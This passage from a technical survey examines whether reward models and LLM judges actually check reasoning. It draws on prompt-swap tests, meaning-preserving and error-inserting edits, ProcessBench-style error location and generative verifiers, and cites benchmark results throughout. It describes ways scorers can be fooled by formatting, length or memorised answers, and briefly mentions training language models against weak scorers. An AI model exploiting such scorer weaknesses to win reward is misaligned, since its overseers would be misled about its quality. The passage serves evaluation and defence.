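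But a reward model that verifies reasoning could produce the same result. Solutions to math problems usually restate the facts they use, and many mistakes are visible without the question. Of the three wrong solutions to the shirt problem, only C, which assumes a 25% discount, can't be rejected without the prompt. Solution B lists the facts that contradict its method, and D contains a false addition. Without the prompt, a perfect verifier would miss only mistakes like the one in C, where the solution misreads the question but is otherwise sound.

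The two Llama models and the larger Skywork model evidently used the question when they had one. With another problem's question, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection, and the Skywork model lost nearly all of its improvement. These results are harder to reconcile with a preference for coherence alone, because a reward model that scored only how well the steps fit together should select equally well under any question.

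The effect of new numbers supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is more limited. It comes from plots for one small reward model, with no best-of-n results. Absolute differences also don't show whether the scores of right solutions fell, as they should have. And a reward model could change its scores without verifying anything if it had learned to look for the question's numbers in the solution.

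A developer can rule out this kind of number matching by keeping the numbers and changing what they mean. The right answer to "A shirt costs $40 before a 20% discount. What does it cost after the discount?" is $32. Solution A still uses the price and discount given in the prompt, but it is now wrong.

### Scoring answers under the wrong prompt

Tests on chat answers leave little doubt that reward models use the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored each of 1,038 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, under its own prompt and several wrong ones. They counted how often the answer's own prompt gave it the highest score. The table shows the results for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

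| Reward model | Four random prompts | Four most similar prompts | Three related tasks | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 97% | 97% | 77% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 96% | 97% | 72% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 88% | 96% | 77% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 99% | 96% | 94% | 73% |
| URM-8B | 99% | 98% | 96% | 79% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 93% | 96% | 69% |

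Guessing would be right 20% of the time with four wrong prompts and 25% with three. The most similar prompts came from the same dataset and were chosen by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. A language model wrote the related tasks, which asked for something different on a similar theme. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, LLM judges did nearly as well as the reward models. The answer's own prompt beat all four random ones 86% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 96% with Llama-3.1-70B.

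These results rule out scorers that respond only to surface cues or internal consistency. They don't show that a scorer verifies reasoning, because an answer can be relevant to its prompt without being correct. All four solutions to the shirt problem are about a shirt and a discount, so all would probably score higher under that prompt than under one about volcanoes. A program that counted the words shared by prompt and answer could also pass this test, much as the early off-topic detectors did.

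Accuracy was lowest for the narrower questions, which came from a smaller set of 170 to 199 prompts. This column appears to use one wrong prompt per answer, in which case guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable. For example, a full answer to a question about the causes and effects of inflation would also answer a narrower question about only the causes.

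Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." This is close to deleting the prompt, and it did far more damage on chat answers than Xu and colleagues found on math. When the reward models were given the real prompt on HelpSteer, an answer rated one standard deviation above the other answers to that prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher than they did. With the fixed instruction, the difference ranged from −0.19 to 0.21. Math may differ because a worked solution repeats most of its question, while a chat answer often leaves out what the user asked for. The fixed instruction may also have distorted the scores, since a detailed answer about inflation is an odd reply to "Please respond."

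The results of these tests depend heavily on input formatting. Most of the reward models expect a special marker at the end of the answer. Omitting it reduced the average advantage of an answer's own prompt over random ones from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for three other models. A tester who formats the input incorrectly could therefore wrongly conclude that a reward model nearly ignores the prompt.

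### Score differences that come from the prompt alone

Some prompts raise or lower the scores of all their answers. Suppose that a reward model r is replaced by another, r′, that adds an amount c(x) depending only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two answers to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two reward models therefore rank the answers to any one prompt identically and select the same best-of-n answers. They also have the same Bradley-Terry loss, so training on preference pairs doesn't determine c(x). Training on correctness labels constrains c(x), because the score has to work as a probability for each prompt.

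The amount c(x) matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 1.0 and 0.2, and two answers to another score 0.6 and 0.4. A developer who keeps the best two of the four keeps one answer to each prompt. If c(x) adds 2 to both scores for the second prompt, the developer keeps both answers to that prompt instead. Any fixed cutoff, such as keeping every answer that scores above 0.5, has the same problem.

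Removing differences in average score between prompts isn't always an improvement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the highest-scoring 30% of 1,512 HelpSteer answers, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on 12 separate reference answers. The subtraction didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better answers overall, and the original scores partly reflected this.

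A reward model can also be better at ranking answers to the same prompt but worse at selecting answers across prompts. The researchers trained versions of a small model on the same ratings, with and without the part of the loss that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. The version without that part ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%) and would have done better on the usual benchmarks, but the answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

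The amount c(x) also complicates the tests in this section, because they compare one answer's scores under two prompts. The absolute differences that Xu and colleagues recorded could include shifts that affected every solution to a question equally. Such shifts would not change which solution best-of-n picks, so their selection results don't have this problem.

To check for such shifts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same polite, empty reply under every prompt. The original prompt outscored all four random ones 19% to 21% of the time, which is what guessing would give. So the high accuracies with random prompts came from the match between prompt and answer. With related tasks, guessing would give 25%, but two of the reward models favored the original prompt more often, DPA-Mistral-7B 43% of the time and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 47%. Part of their result in the related-tasks column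 therefore reflects a preference for the prompt itself.

### Changing which answer is right

A stricter test keeps the same answers and changes the prompt so that each answer in turn is the best one. Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 such sets for *RMGAP*. Each set has four answers to one task that differ in style, for example in how formal, detailed or technical they are. Given all four, a language model wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery," one prompt was a request for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

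A scorer that ignores the prompt prefers the same answer under both prompts, so it is right under the prompt written for that answer and wrong under the other. Barring ties, it gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of four answers 25% of the time, regardless of any fixed preference for length or formatting.

Of the 24 scorers, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, ranking 70.0% of them correctly. It picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. It also identified an answer's own prompt among random ones 99% of the time, so it is evidently much better at detecting that an answer is about the wrong subject than that it is written for the wrong reader.

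Scorers were also sensitive to how the prompt was worded. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for the original prompt and its two paraphrases only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four answers at once, was about as accurate but gave identical rankings only 16% of the time. Four answers can be ordered 24 ways, and even a small change that reverses two close scores counts as an inconsistency.

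The answers in these sets differ in style, not correctness. Zhou and Li checked that the math and code answers were right, so a scorer could get a perfect result without detecting any mistakes. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets.

The same design can test correctness. Solution A is right for a 20% discount and C for a 25% discount, and they have almost the same wording. A developer can score both under both prompts. Here are some invented scores:

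| Prompt | Solution A | Solution C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% discount | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 25% discount | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The scorer scores A above C by 0.8 when A is right and by 0.2 when C is right. Swapping the prompt narrows the gap by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is the right direction but not enough to change the ranking. If the developer had tested only the 20% prompt, the scorer would have looked correct.

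### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

The table can be divided into parts that show why the ranking didn't change. Any set of scores for the same answers under several prompts has the form:

r(x, y) = a + c(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

Here a is the overall average, c(x) is how far the prompt's average lies above or below it, and b(y) is the same for the answer. The remainder, m(x, y), depends on the combination of prompt and answer. In the example, A averages 1.75 and C averages 1.25, so b(y) gives A a lead of 0.5 under either prompt. The m(x, y) term adds 0.3 to that lead under the first prompt and subtracts 0.3 under the second, so A leads by 0.8 and 0.2 respectively.

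*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides rewards in a similar way, into a prompt-free part that depends only on the answer and a prompt-related part that depends on both the prompt and the answer. It separates them using information theory instead of the simple averages above, then uses the prompt-free part to prioritize training examples.

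Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided real scores in a similar way. The match between an answer and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times the effect of the answer alone. But most of the wrong prompts were about other subjects, so the match mainly measures relevance. If the prompts differed only in a number, the same calculation would measure something closer to correctness, and the part of the score that depends on the prompt would probably be much smaller.

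A large prompt-free part can be legitimate. The false addition in solution D is a mistake under any prompt, so a scorer that verifies should penalize it every time. The prompt-free part is a problem when it comes from length or formatting, or when it outweighs the match with the prompt, as in the invented example.

### Benchmarks that reveal the right answer

A scorer that does well without the prompt may be exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that in the math section of RewardBench, the right solutions box their final result, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer." A reward model that gives boxed results higher scores could do well without reading the math, and one that gives results under the heading higher scores could do worse than guessing.

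Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models did far better on these problems after training on math solutions than after training on chat. The formatting may have helped them if the math training data had a similar pattern.

A simple classifier trained on the answers alone, as in natural language inference, can show whether the benchmark's correct answers are identifiable without the prompt. This is a test of the benchmark, unlike deleting the prompt from a scorer's input, which tests the scorer. High accuracy from the classifier doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed, because some wrong answers contain mistakes that are visible in the answer itself. Restricting the classifier to stylistic features, such as sentence length, avoids this ambiguity.

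In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 2,830 pairs of answers to personal questions. Each question came with a list of things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and one that avoided them, so both could be good in general but only one suited the user.

One classifier used the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of," and another used five measures of style, including length and punctuation. Their accuracies ranged from 61% to 65% across the benchmark's three subject areas. The researchers also had a language model paraphrase every answer, which changed the average accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. They conclude that scorers can't rely on stylistic shortcuts in this benchmark.

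That conclusion seems too strong. The style classifiers beat the 50% expected from guessing, so style alone gives some information about which answer is right. In the paraphrasing experiment, the six reward models averaged 60% to 68% on the original answers, hardly better than the style classifiers. The paraphrases show that the reward models don't depend on exact wording, but they could still rely on length and level of detail, which a paraphrase can preserve.

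Human raters also found the chosen answers more helpful in general, giving them an average of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. A scorer could therefore pick the right answer fairly often without knowing anything about the user.

In the main experiment, the scorers saw the question but neither the user's history nor the list of wants, because Ma and colleagues found that adding the raw history made most reward models less accurate. The best scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72% to 76% of the pairs, depending on the subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute such accuracies to an overlap between what these users wanted and what most people want.

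These results are effectively a baseline with the decisive part of the prompt removed. When Gemini 3 Flash also received the user's history and the list of wants, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to between 98% and 99%. That increase measures how much the missing information contributed, though Gemini may have recognized which answers followed the list more easily because it had written them.

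## Changing the reasoning while keeping its appearance

Editing the prompt shows whether a scorer connects an answer to its question. To test whether it checks the steps, a developer can keep the prompt fixed and edit sound solutions in two ways. Rewording a solution without changing its reasoning should leave its score unchanged, while introducing a false step in the same style should lower it.

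### Making and checking the pairs

Solution A to the shirt problem could have these versions:

| Version | Text | Score should |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "After the discount the shirt costs 80% of the old price. 40 / 0.8 = 50." | start high |
| Reworded | "The sale price is four fifths of the old one, so the old price was 40 / 0.8 = 50." | stay the same |
| False step, new result | "After the discount the shirt costs 75% of the old price. 40 / 0.75 = 53.33." | fall |
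| False step, same result | "After the discount the shirt costs 75% of the old price. 40 / 0.8 = 50." | fall |

A scorer that has stored 50 as the answer will reject the third version whatever its steps are, but it will accept the fourth.

The developer should start with solutions that experts have found sound and that the scorer rates highly, because a score near 0 has no room to fall. A language model can then write the edited copies, putting a false step in some and a true but unnecessary sentence in the same place in others. If the score also falls for the copies with the true sentence, the scorer is reacting to the interruption rather than the error.

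Someone who hasn't seen the scores then checks that each rewording is still valid and that each inserted error is actually an error. The developer also sets the pass marks before scoring anything. For example, 95% of rewordings must change the score by less than 0.1, and 90% of inserted errors must lower the score to below 0.5, the cutoff for accepting a solution.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to each of 300 sound solutions and to every reworded copy, so style has no effect on its scores. When a false step is added, the scores of 200 solutions fall to 0.05 and the other 100 stay at 0.95. The scorer has caught only 67% of the errors (with a 95% interval of 61% to 72%) and fails the test, even though its average change of −0.60 looks like a strong reaction to errors. A scorer that lowered all 300 scores to 0.35 would have the same average change and catch every error.

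Missing a third of errors matters a lot in best-of-n sampling. If a model writes eight flawed solutions and the scorer misses each flaw independently with probability 1/3, the scorer accepts at least one solution 96% of the time, and the user receives a flawed answer. The missed errors may also all be of one kind, such as false premises, so the developer should report results for each kind separately.

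### Eight edits to math solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They took solutions from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of math solutions in which experts marked the first error, and used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit. Four preserved the meaning: rephrasing, adding words, removing words, and changing the order within a step. The other four swapped in an unrelated question, changed the question's numbers, inserted a false assumption, or removed the question.

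Both models give each step a score from 0 to 1. For Skywork, the researchers used the last step's score, because the model estimates the chance of success. For Qwen, they used the lowest score, because the model looks for the first error. The table gives the average change, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Edit | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.01 (0.03) |
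| More words | −0.03 (0.06) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Fewer words | −0.04 (0.07) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Reordering | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.08) |
| Unrelated question | −0.20 (0.25) | −0.32 (0.35) |
| New numbers in the question | −0.45 (0.30) | −0.85 (0.25) |
| False assumption | −0.15 (0.30) | −0.78 (0.35) |
| No question | −0.20 (0.25) | −0.07 (0.15) |

The meaning-preserving edits moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. Both models only partly detected the false assumptions. Qwen's score changes clustered at −1 and near 0, so it rejected many of these solutions outright and barely changed its scores for others. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, an average of −0.78 would mean that Qwen missed 22% of the false assumptions. Skywork's score changes were smaller and more spread out.

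The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. Its text and plots show Skywork's score changes peaking near −0.8 and Qwen's mostly staying near 0, but the averages show a larger fall for Qwen. Skywork's average and standard deviation imply that at most 15% of its scores fell by 0.8 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a peak there. Xu and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the text, because a Skywork model of the same size became almost useless for selecting solutions when it was given another problem's question.

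The checking may also have affected the results. GPT-4o checked all the edits, but people reviewed only those that changed the score by more than 0.5. A harmless inserted "error" would usually change the score little, so no person would have reviewed it, and it would count against the scorer.

### Are these models fluency detectors?

Changing the numbers in a question while leaving the solution untouched lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. The solution was exactly as fluent as before, so the models must be detecting more than fluency, even if only whether the numbers match. These tests alone therefore don't establish Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning.

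A verifier would also give stable scores under rewording. The reworded solutions were presumably about as fluent as the originals, so the experiment didn't vary fluency much. A direct test would add broken grammar and awkward phrasing to sound solutions and measure whether their scores fell.

The two models' different weaknesses partly match what they were trained to predict. In one published example, the solution to a remainder problem adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. If the solution still reaches the right result, the added assumption should have little effect on the score from a model that estimates the chance of success, but it should lower the score from a model that looks for the first error. The small change in Skywork's scores may therefore reflect its training target more than a preference for fluent text.

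Both models check some things and miss others, which is still a serious weakness in a training signal. A later section covers the researchers' stronger evidence, which comes from training language models against these scorers.

### Style against substance

Ordinary reward models for chat have had more trouble with style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, math and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model couldn't pick the right answer by recognizing the stronger writer. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings.

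Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. The right answer is in the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard ones. A reward model that always prefers the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, for an average of 50%.

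Skywork-Reward, one of the leading reward models of 2024, averaged about 70% accuracy but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" in a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat lowered one reward model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

In the math part of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues classified solutions as right or wrong by their final results, so a reward model that recalls or computes the result can choose correctly without checking the steps.

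*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation. It usually edited both answers in a pair and checked whether the reward model still preferred the right one. A slightly lower raw score isn't necessarily an error, since a typo might justify it, but typos in both answers shouldn't make the model prefer the worse one.

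Some edits were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the right code and "# good" to every line of the wrong code. Another edit swapped the formats of right and wrong solutions in RewardBench's math section, where the format gives away which solution is right. This lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had relied partly on format, though it still did better than guessing.

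Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with a standard reward model.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, edited | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
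| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The training reduced the damage from edits, including kinds of edits it hadn't covered. But accuracy on the original answers fell by 2 to 6 points, and on safety, the new model was also less accurate on edited answers. Learning to ignore wording doesn't teach a reward model to find errors, so a developer needs both halves of the paired test.

### A statistical test for perturbed inputs

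An edit can also weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this with the Bradley-Terry probability that the right answer wins. For each pair i, they subtract the probability after the edit from the probability before it:

dᵢ = Pᵢ(before) − Pᵢ(after)

effect size = mean(d) / SD(d), and t = mean(d) / (SD(d) / √N)

If the edit has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and recalculates t each time. The p-value is the share of these runs in which t is at least as large as the t from the original data.

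Suppose an edit lowers the probability by 0.02 on average over 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then t is 2.0, the p-value is about 0.02, and the effect size is 0.1. Zang and colleagues fail a reward model only if the result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin chosen by the user. With a margin of 0.2, the model in this example passes. Without the margin, even a trivial drop would count as a failure if the test set were large enough.

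They test ten kinds of edit. Even if no edit had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds when there are many tests, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

The effect size depends on the spread as well as the drop. If every probability falls by about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effect size is 1.0, although the drop hardly matters. A developer should therefore look at the average drop in probability too.

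The same calculation can test whether inserted errors lower a score, but it isn't enough by itself. In the example with 300 solutions, the effect size is 1.4 and t is about 24. That is overwhelming evidence that errors lower the score on average, even though the scorer misses a third of them.

### Locating errors that models really make

Inserted errors may differ from the ones language models make on their own. ProcessBench avoids this by using 3,400 unedited solutions that 12 Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The researchers kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on the first wrong step or agreed that there were no errors, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement.

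A scorer has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of a, its accuracy on flawed solutions, and b, its accuracy on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that accepts everything has an F1 of 0. One that locates 60% of errors and accepts 90% of sound solutions scores 72%.

In 2024, Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on estimated value labels, scored 47.9% on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and 23.8% on its hardest set. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on human correctness labels, after removing ProcessBench's problems from the training data, and it scored 68.2% and 44.3%. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to find the error, averaged 87.9% over the four sets.

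*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ProcessBench and on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The language models in the table reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | ProcessBench | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3% | 37.4% |
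| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8% | 28.7% |

The process reward models performed nearly as well as the language models on math but fell much further behind on other subjects. Both process reward models in the table were trained only on math. On flawed science and logic solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the four best language models tested without long reasoning. The language models more often flagged a correct step before the real error (29% versus 23%), and GPT-5.5 did so in 42% of flawed solutions.

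ProcessBench's solutions come from older models, whose errors tend to be easier to find. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. Most of the problems, including many proofs, have no short final answer, so a scorer can't rely on recalling one.

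Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% at locating the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3% on this benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 69.7%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak scorers marked nearly every step as correct. Qwen's drop has several possible causes, including harder problems and stricter grading, which counts a step as wrong if it isn't sufficiently justified.

GPT-5 scored 85.8% on a different task, judging every step separately. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.3% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. With the paper's own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7%. A panel of five models that discussed their findings reached 84.4%. Three copies of the smaller gpt-oss-120b together reached 82.3%, 13 points above the best single copy, mostly because they found more errors. So some of a judge's misses are random, and another attempt can catch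 them.

The wording of the grading prompt can matter as much as the model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on valid and flawed proofs) by 27.3%. Smaller open models accepted flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, regardless of the prompt.

### Right answers reached by invalid steps

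Solutions that reach the right answer through a false step, like D in the shirt problem, are the best way to tell whether a scorer checks the reasoning or recalls the answer. They are also common. In ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% of those in the next two sets, and 51.8% of those in the hardest set.

Without these solutions, a scorer that only checks answers can appear to verify reasoning on a benchmark. ProcessBench contains 1,700 solutions with wrong results and 1,700 with right ones, and 521 of those with right results have a flawed step. A scorer that only compared the final result with the correct one would flag 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions, or 77%, and accept all 1,179 sound ones. If it had to detect errors but not locate them, its F1 would be 87%.

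*OPV* (2025), a paper on training verifiers for long solutions, reports that most reasoning models exceed 90% on this easier task but most open ones struggle to locate the error. A score slightly above 90% is therefore only modest evidence that a model checks steps. On the 1,700 right-answer solutions alone, the answer-comparing scorer would accept every solution and have an F1 of 0, so a developer should report results for that group separately.

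These solutions also need human labels. Wang and colleagues had a panel of four models examine 1,920 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super to problems from AIME 2026, a US math competition. The panel reported at least a minor defect in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers. Some of these reports may be false alarms, since no person checked them.

A scorer that measures internal consistency may also reject a flawed solution with the right answer. The shirt solution that mentions 75% and then divides by 0.8 contradicts itself, so such a scorer could reject it without using the prompt. The test set therefore also needs wrong solutions that are internally consistent, like C.

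## Judges that write out reasoning before they score

An ordinary reward model returns only a number, but many newer scorers write out reasoning first. Such a judge can reach the right verdict without checking the answer's steps, either by solving the problem independently or by using a memorized result, even if its written reasoning looks like a check.

### From a critique to a score

A generative verifier is a language model trained to judge answers by producing text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) built two versions. The simpler one receives the prompt, the answer and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. It did about as well as or slightly better than a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number.

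The other version first writes a critique v, which goes through the solution step by step. The score is then the probability of "Yes" given the prompt x, the answer y and the critique. Two critiques of the same answer can reach different verdicts, so the researchers averaged over K critiques, usually 32:

score(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

If three critiques give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.4. A scalar reward model can't use extra computation this way, because running it again gives the same number.

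In one of their examples, two streaming services normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution missed the word "each" and gave a price of $8 for the pair instead of $16. A scalar reward model scored it 0.999, while the generative verifier worked out the $16 in its critiques and scored it 0.0015. As in solution C to the shirt problem, the steps are consistent with each other but not with the prompt.

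### Training the critique

Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write critiques of grade-school math solutions. They showed it a reference solution to make errors easier to find, and kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. Smaller Gemma models then learned to write such critiques without the reference. Also training the verifiers to write correct solutions made them better judges on every task tested, but too much of it made them worse.

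Later reasoning reward models, such as RM-R1 and J1, were trained with reinforcement learning. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with ordinary preference pairs. The model writes several critiques of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. In one version, a critique of the chosen answer gets a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that its own score exceeds.

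Suppose the chosen answer's critiques end in scores of 8 and 6, and the rejected answer's in 7 and 5. The critique ending in 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both rejected scores, while the one ending in 6 gets 0.5 because 6 is higher than only one. For the rejected answer, lower scores are better, so the critique ending in 5 gets 1 and the one ending in 7 gets 0.5. Training then makes the critiques with higher rewards more likely for each answer. Another version uses the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair of scores instead of counting correctly ordered pairs.

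The critique affects this reward only through its final score (apart from a small penalty for bad formatting). A false objection that lowers the rejected answer's score therefore receives as much reward as a sound one. *R-Align* (2026) makes the same criticism of generative reward models in general. Zhang and colleagues' filter has this weakness too. With only two possible verdicts, a critique with a guessed verdict passes half the time.

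### Three routes to a correct verdict

A judge that checks the steps of solution A asks whether the sale price is 80% of the old one and whether 40 / 0.8 is 50. A judge that solves the problem works out 50 independently and accepts any solution that ends in 50. A judge that recalls the answer does the same with a result from its training data. The three should respond differently to these tests:

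| Test | Checks the steps | Solves and compares | Recalls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, false step | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| New problem the judge can solve | can judge it | can judge it | can't judge it |
| New problem the judge can't solve | may be able to judge it | can't judge it | can't judge it |
| Correct reference answer supplied | helps little | helps on problems it can't solve | helps on unfamiliar problems |

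In Sun, Yeo and colleagues' experiment with damaged solutions, the models often solved the problem and then compared results, which is direct evidence for the second route.

The critique doesn't always show how the judge reached its score. A language model can write a plausible case for almost any verdict, and one method for grading proofs makes use of this. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, so at least seven of the eight justifications supported a wrong grade. The same model then rated how fair each grade was.

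### Solving problems and judging answers to them

If a judge works by solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the answers, it should judge well only on problems it can solve. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, logic, math and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong. The judge compared them in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right answer both times, or picked it once and called a tie the other time. The researchers also had four models answer the questions directly.

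| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, math | Judges, math | Solves, coding | Judges, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability closely follows solving ability. The overall figures support this, but the gap between the two abilities varies widely by subject. The models were 5 to 27 points better at judging math than at solving it, and 14 to 38 points worse at judging code than at writing it. Both gaps could arise if the models judge by solving the problem themselves and comparing their solution with the ones they are given. Answers to a math problem are easy to compare, and seeing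 both candidates narrows the choice to two. But two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written its own program still has to work out whether another one runs correctly.

The test also encouraged this route by instructing the judge to write its own answer first. It covers only four models, all from 2024. For newer models, Liu and colleagues also find in their survey a close relationship between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy as a judge, especially in math and coding.

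Other results suggest that judging is easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade the steps of their own olympiad solutions. All three graded steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, but the two rates have different baselines. If 30% of the steps are right, a judge that guesses at random will grade about half the steps correctly, and one that rejects every step will grade 70% correctly.

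### Correct and wrong reference answers

Average scores can't show whether judges fail on the same questions that they can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined each question separately. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, experts graded the answers, and five of the models then served as judges.

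The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts about which of two answers was right. It uses Cohen's kappa, which, unlike the quadratic version, counts all disagreements equally.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
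| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

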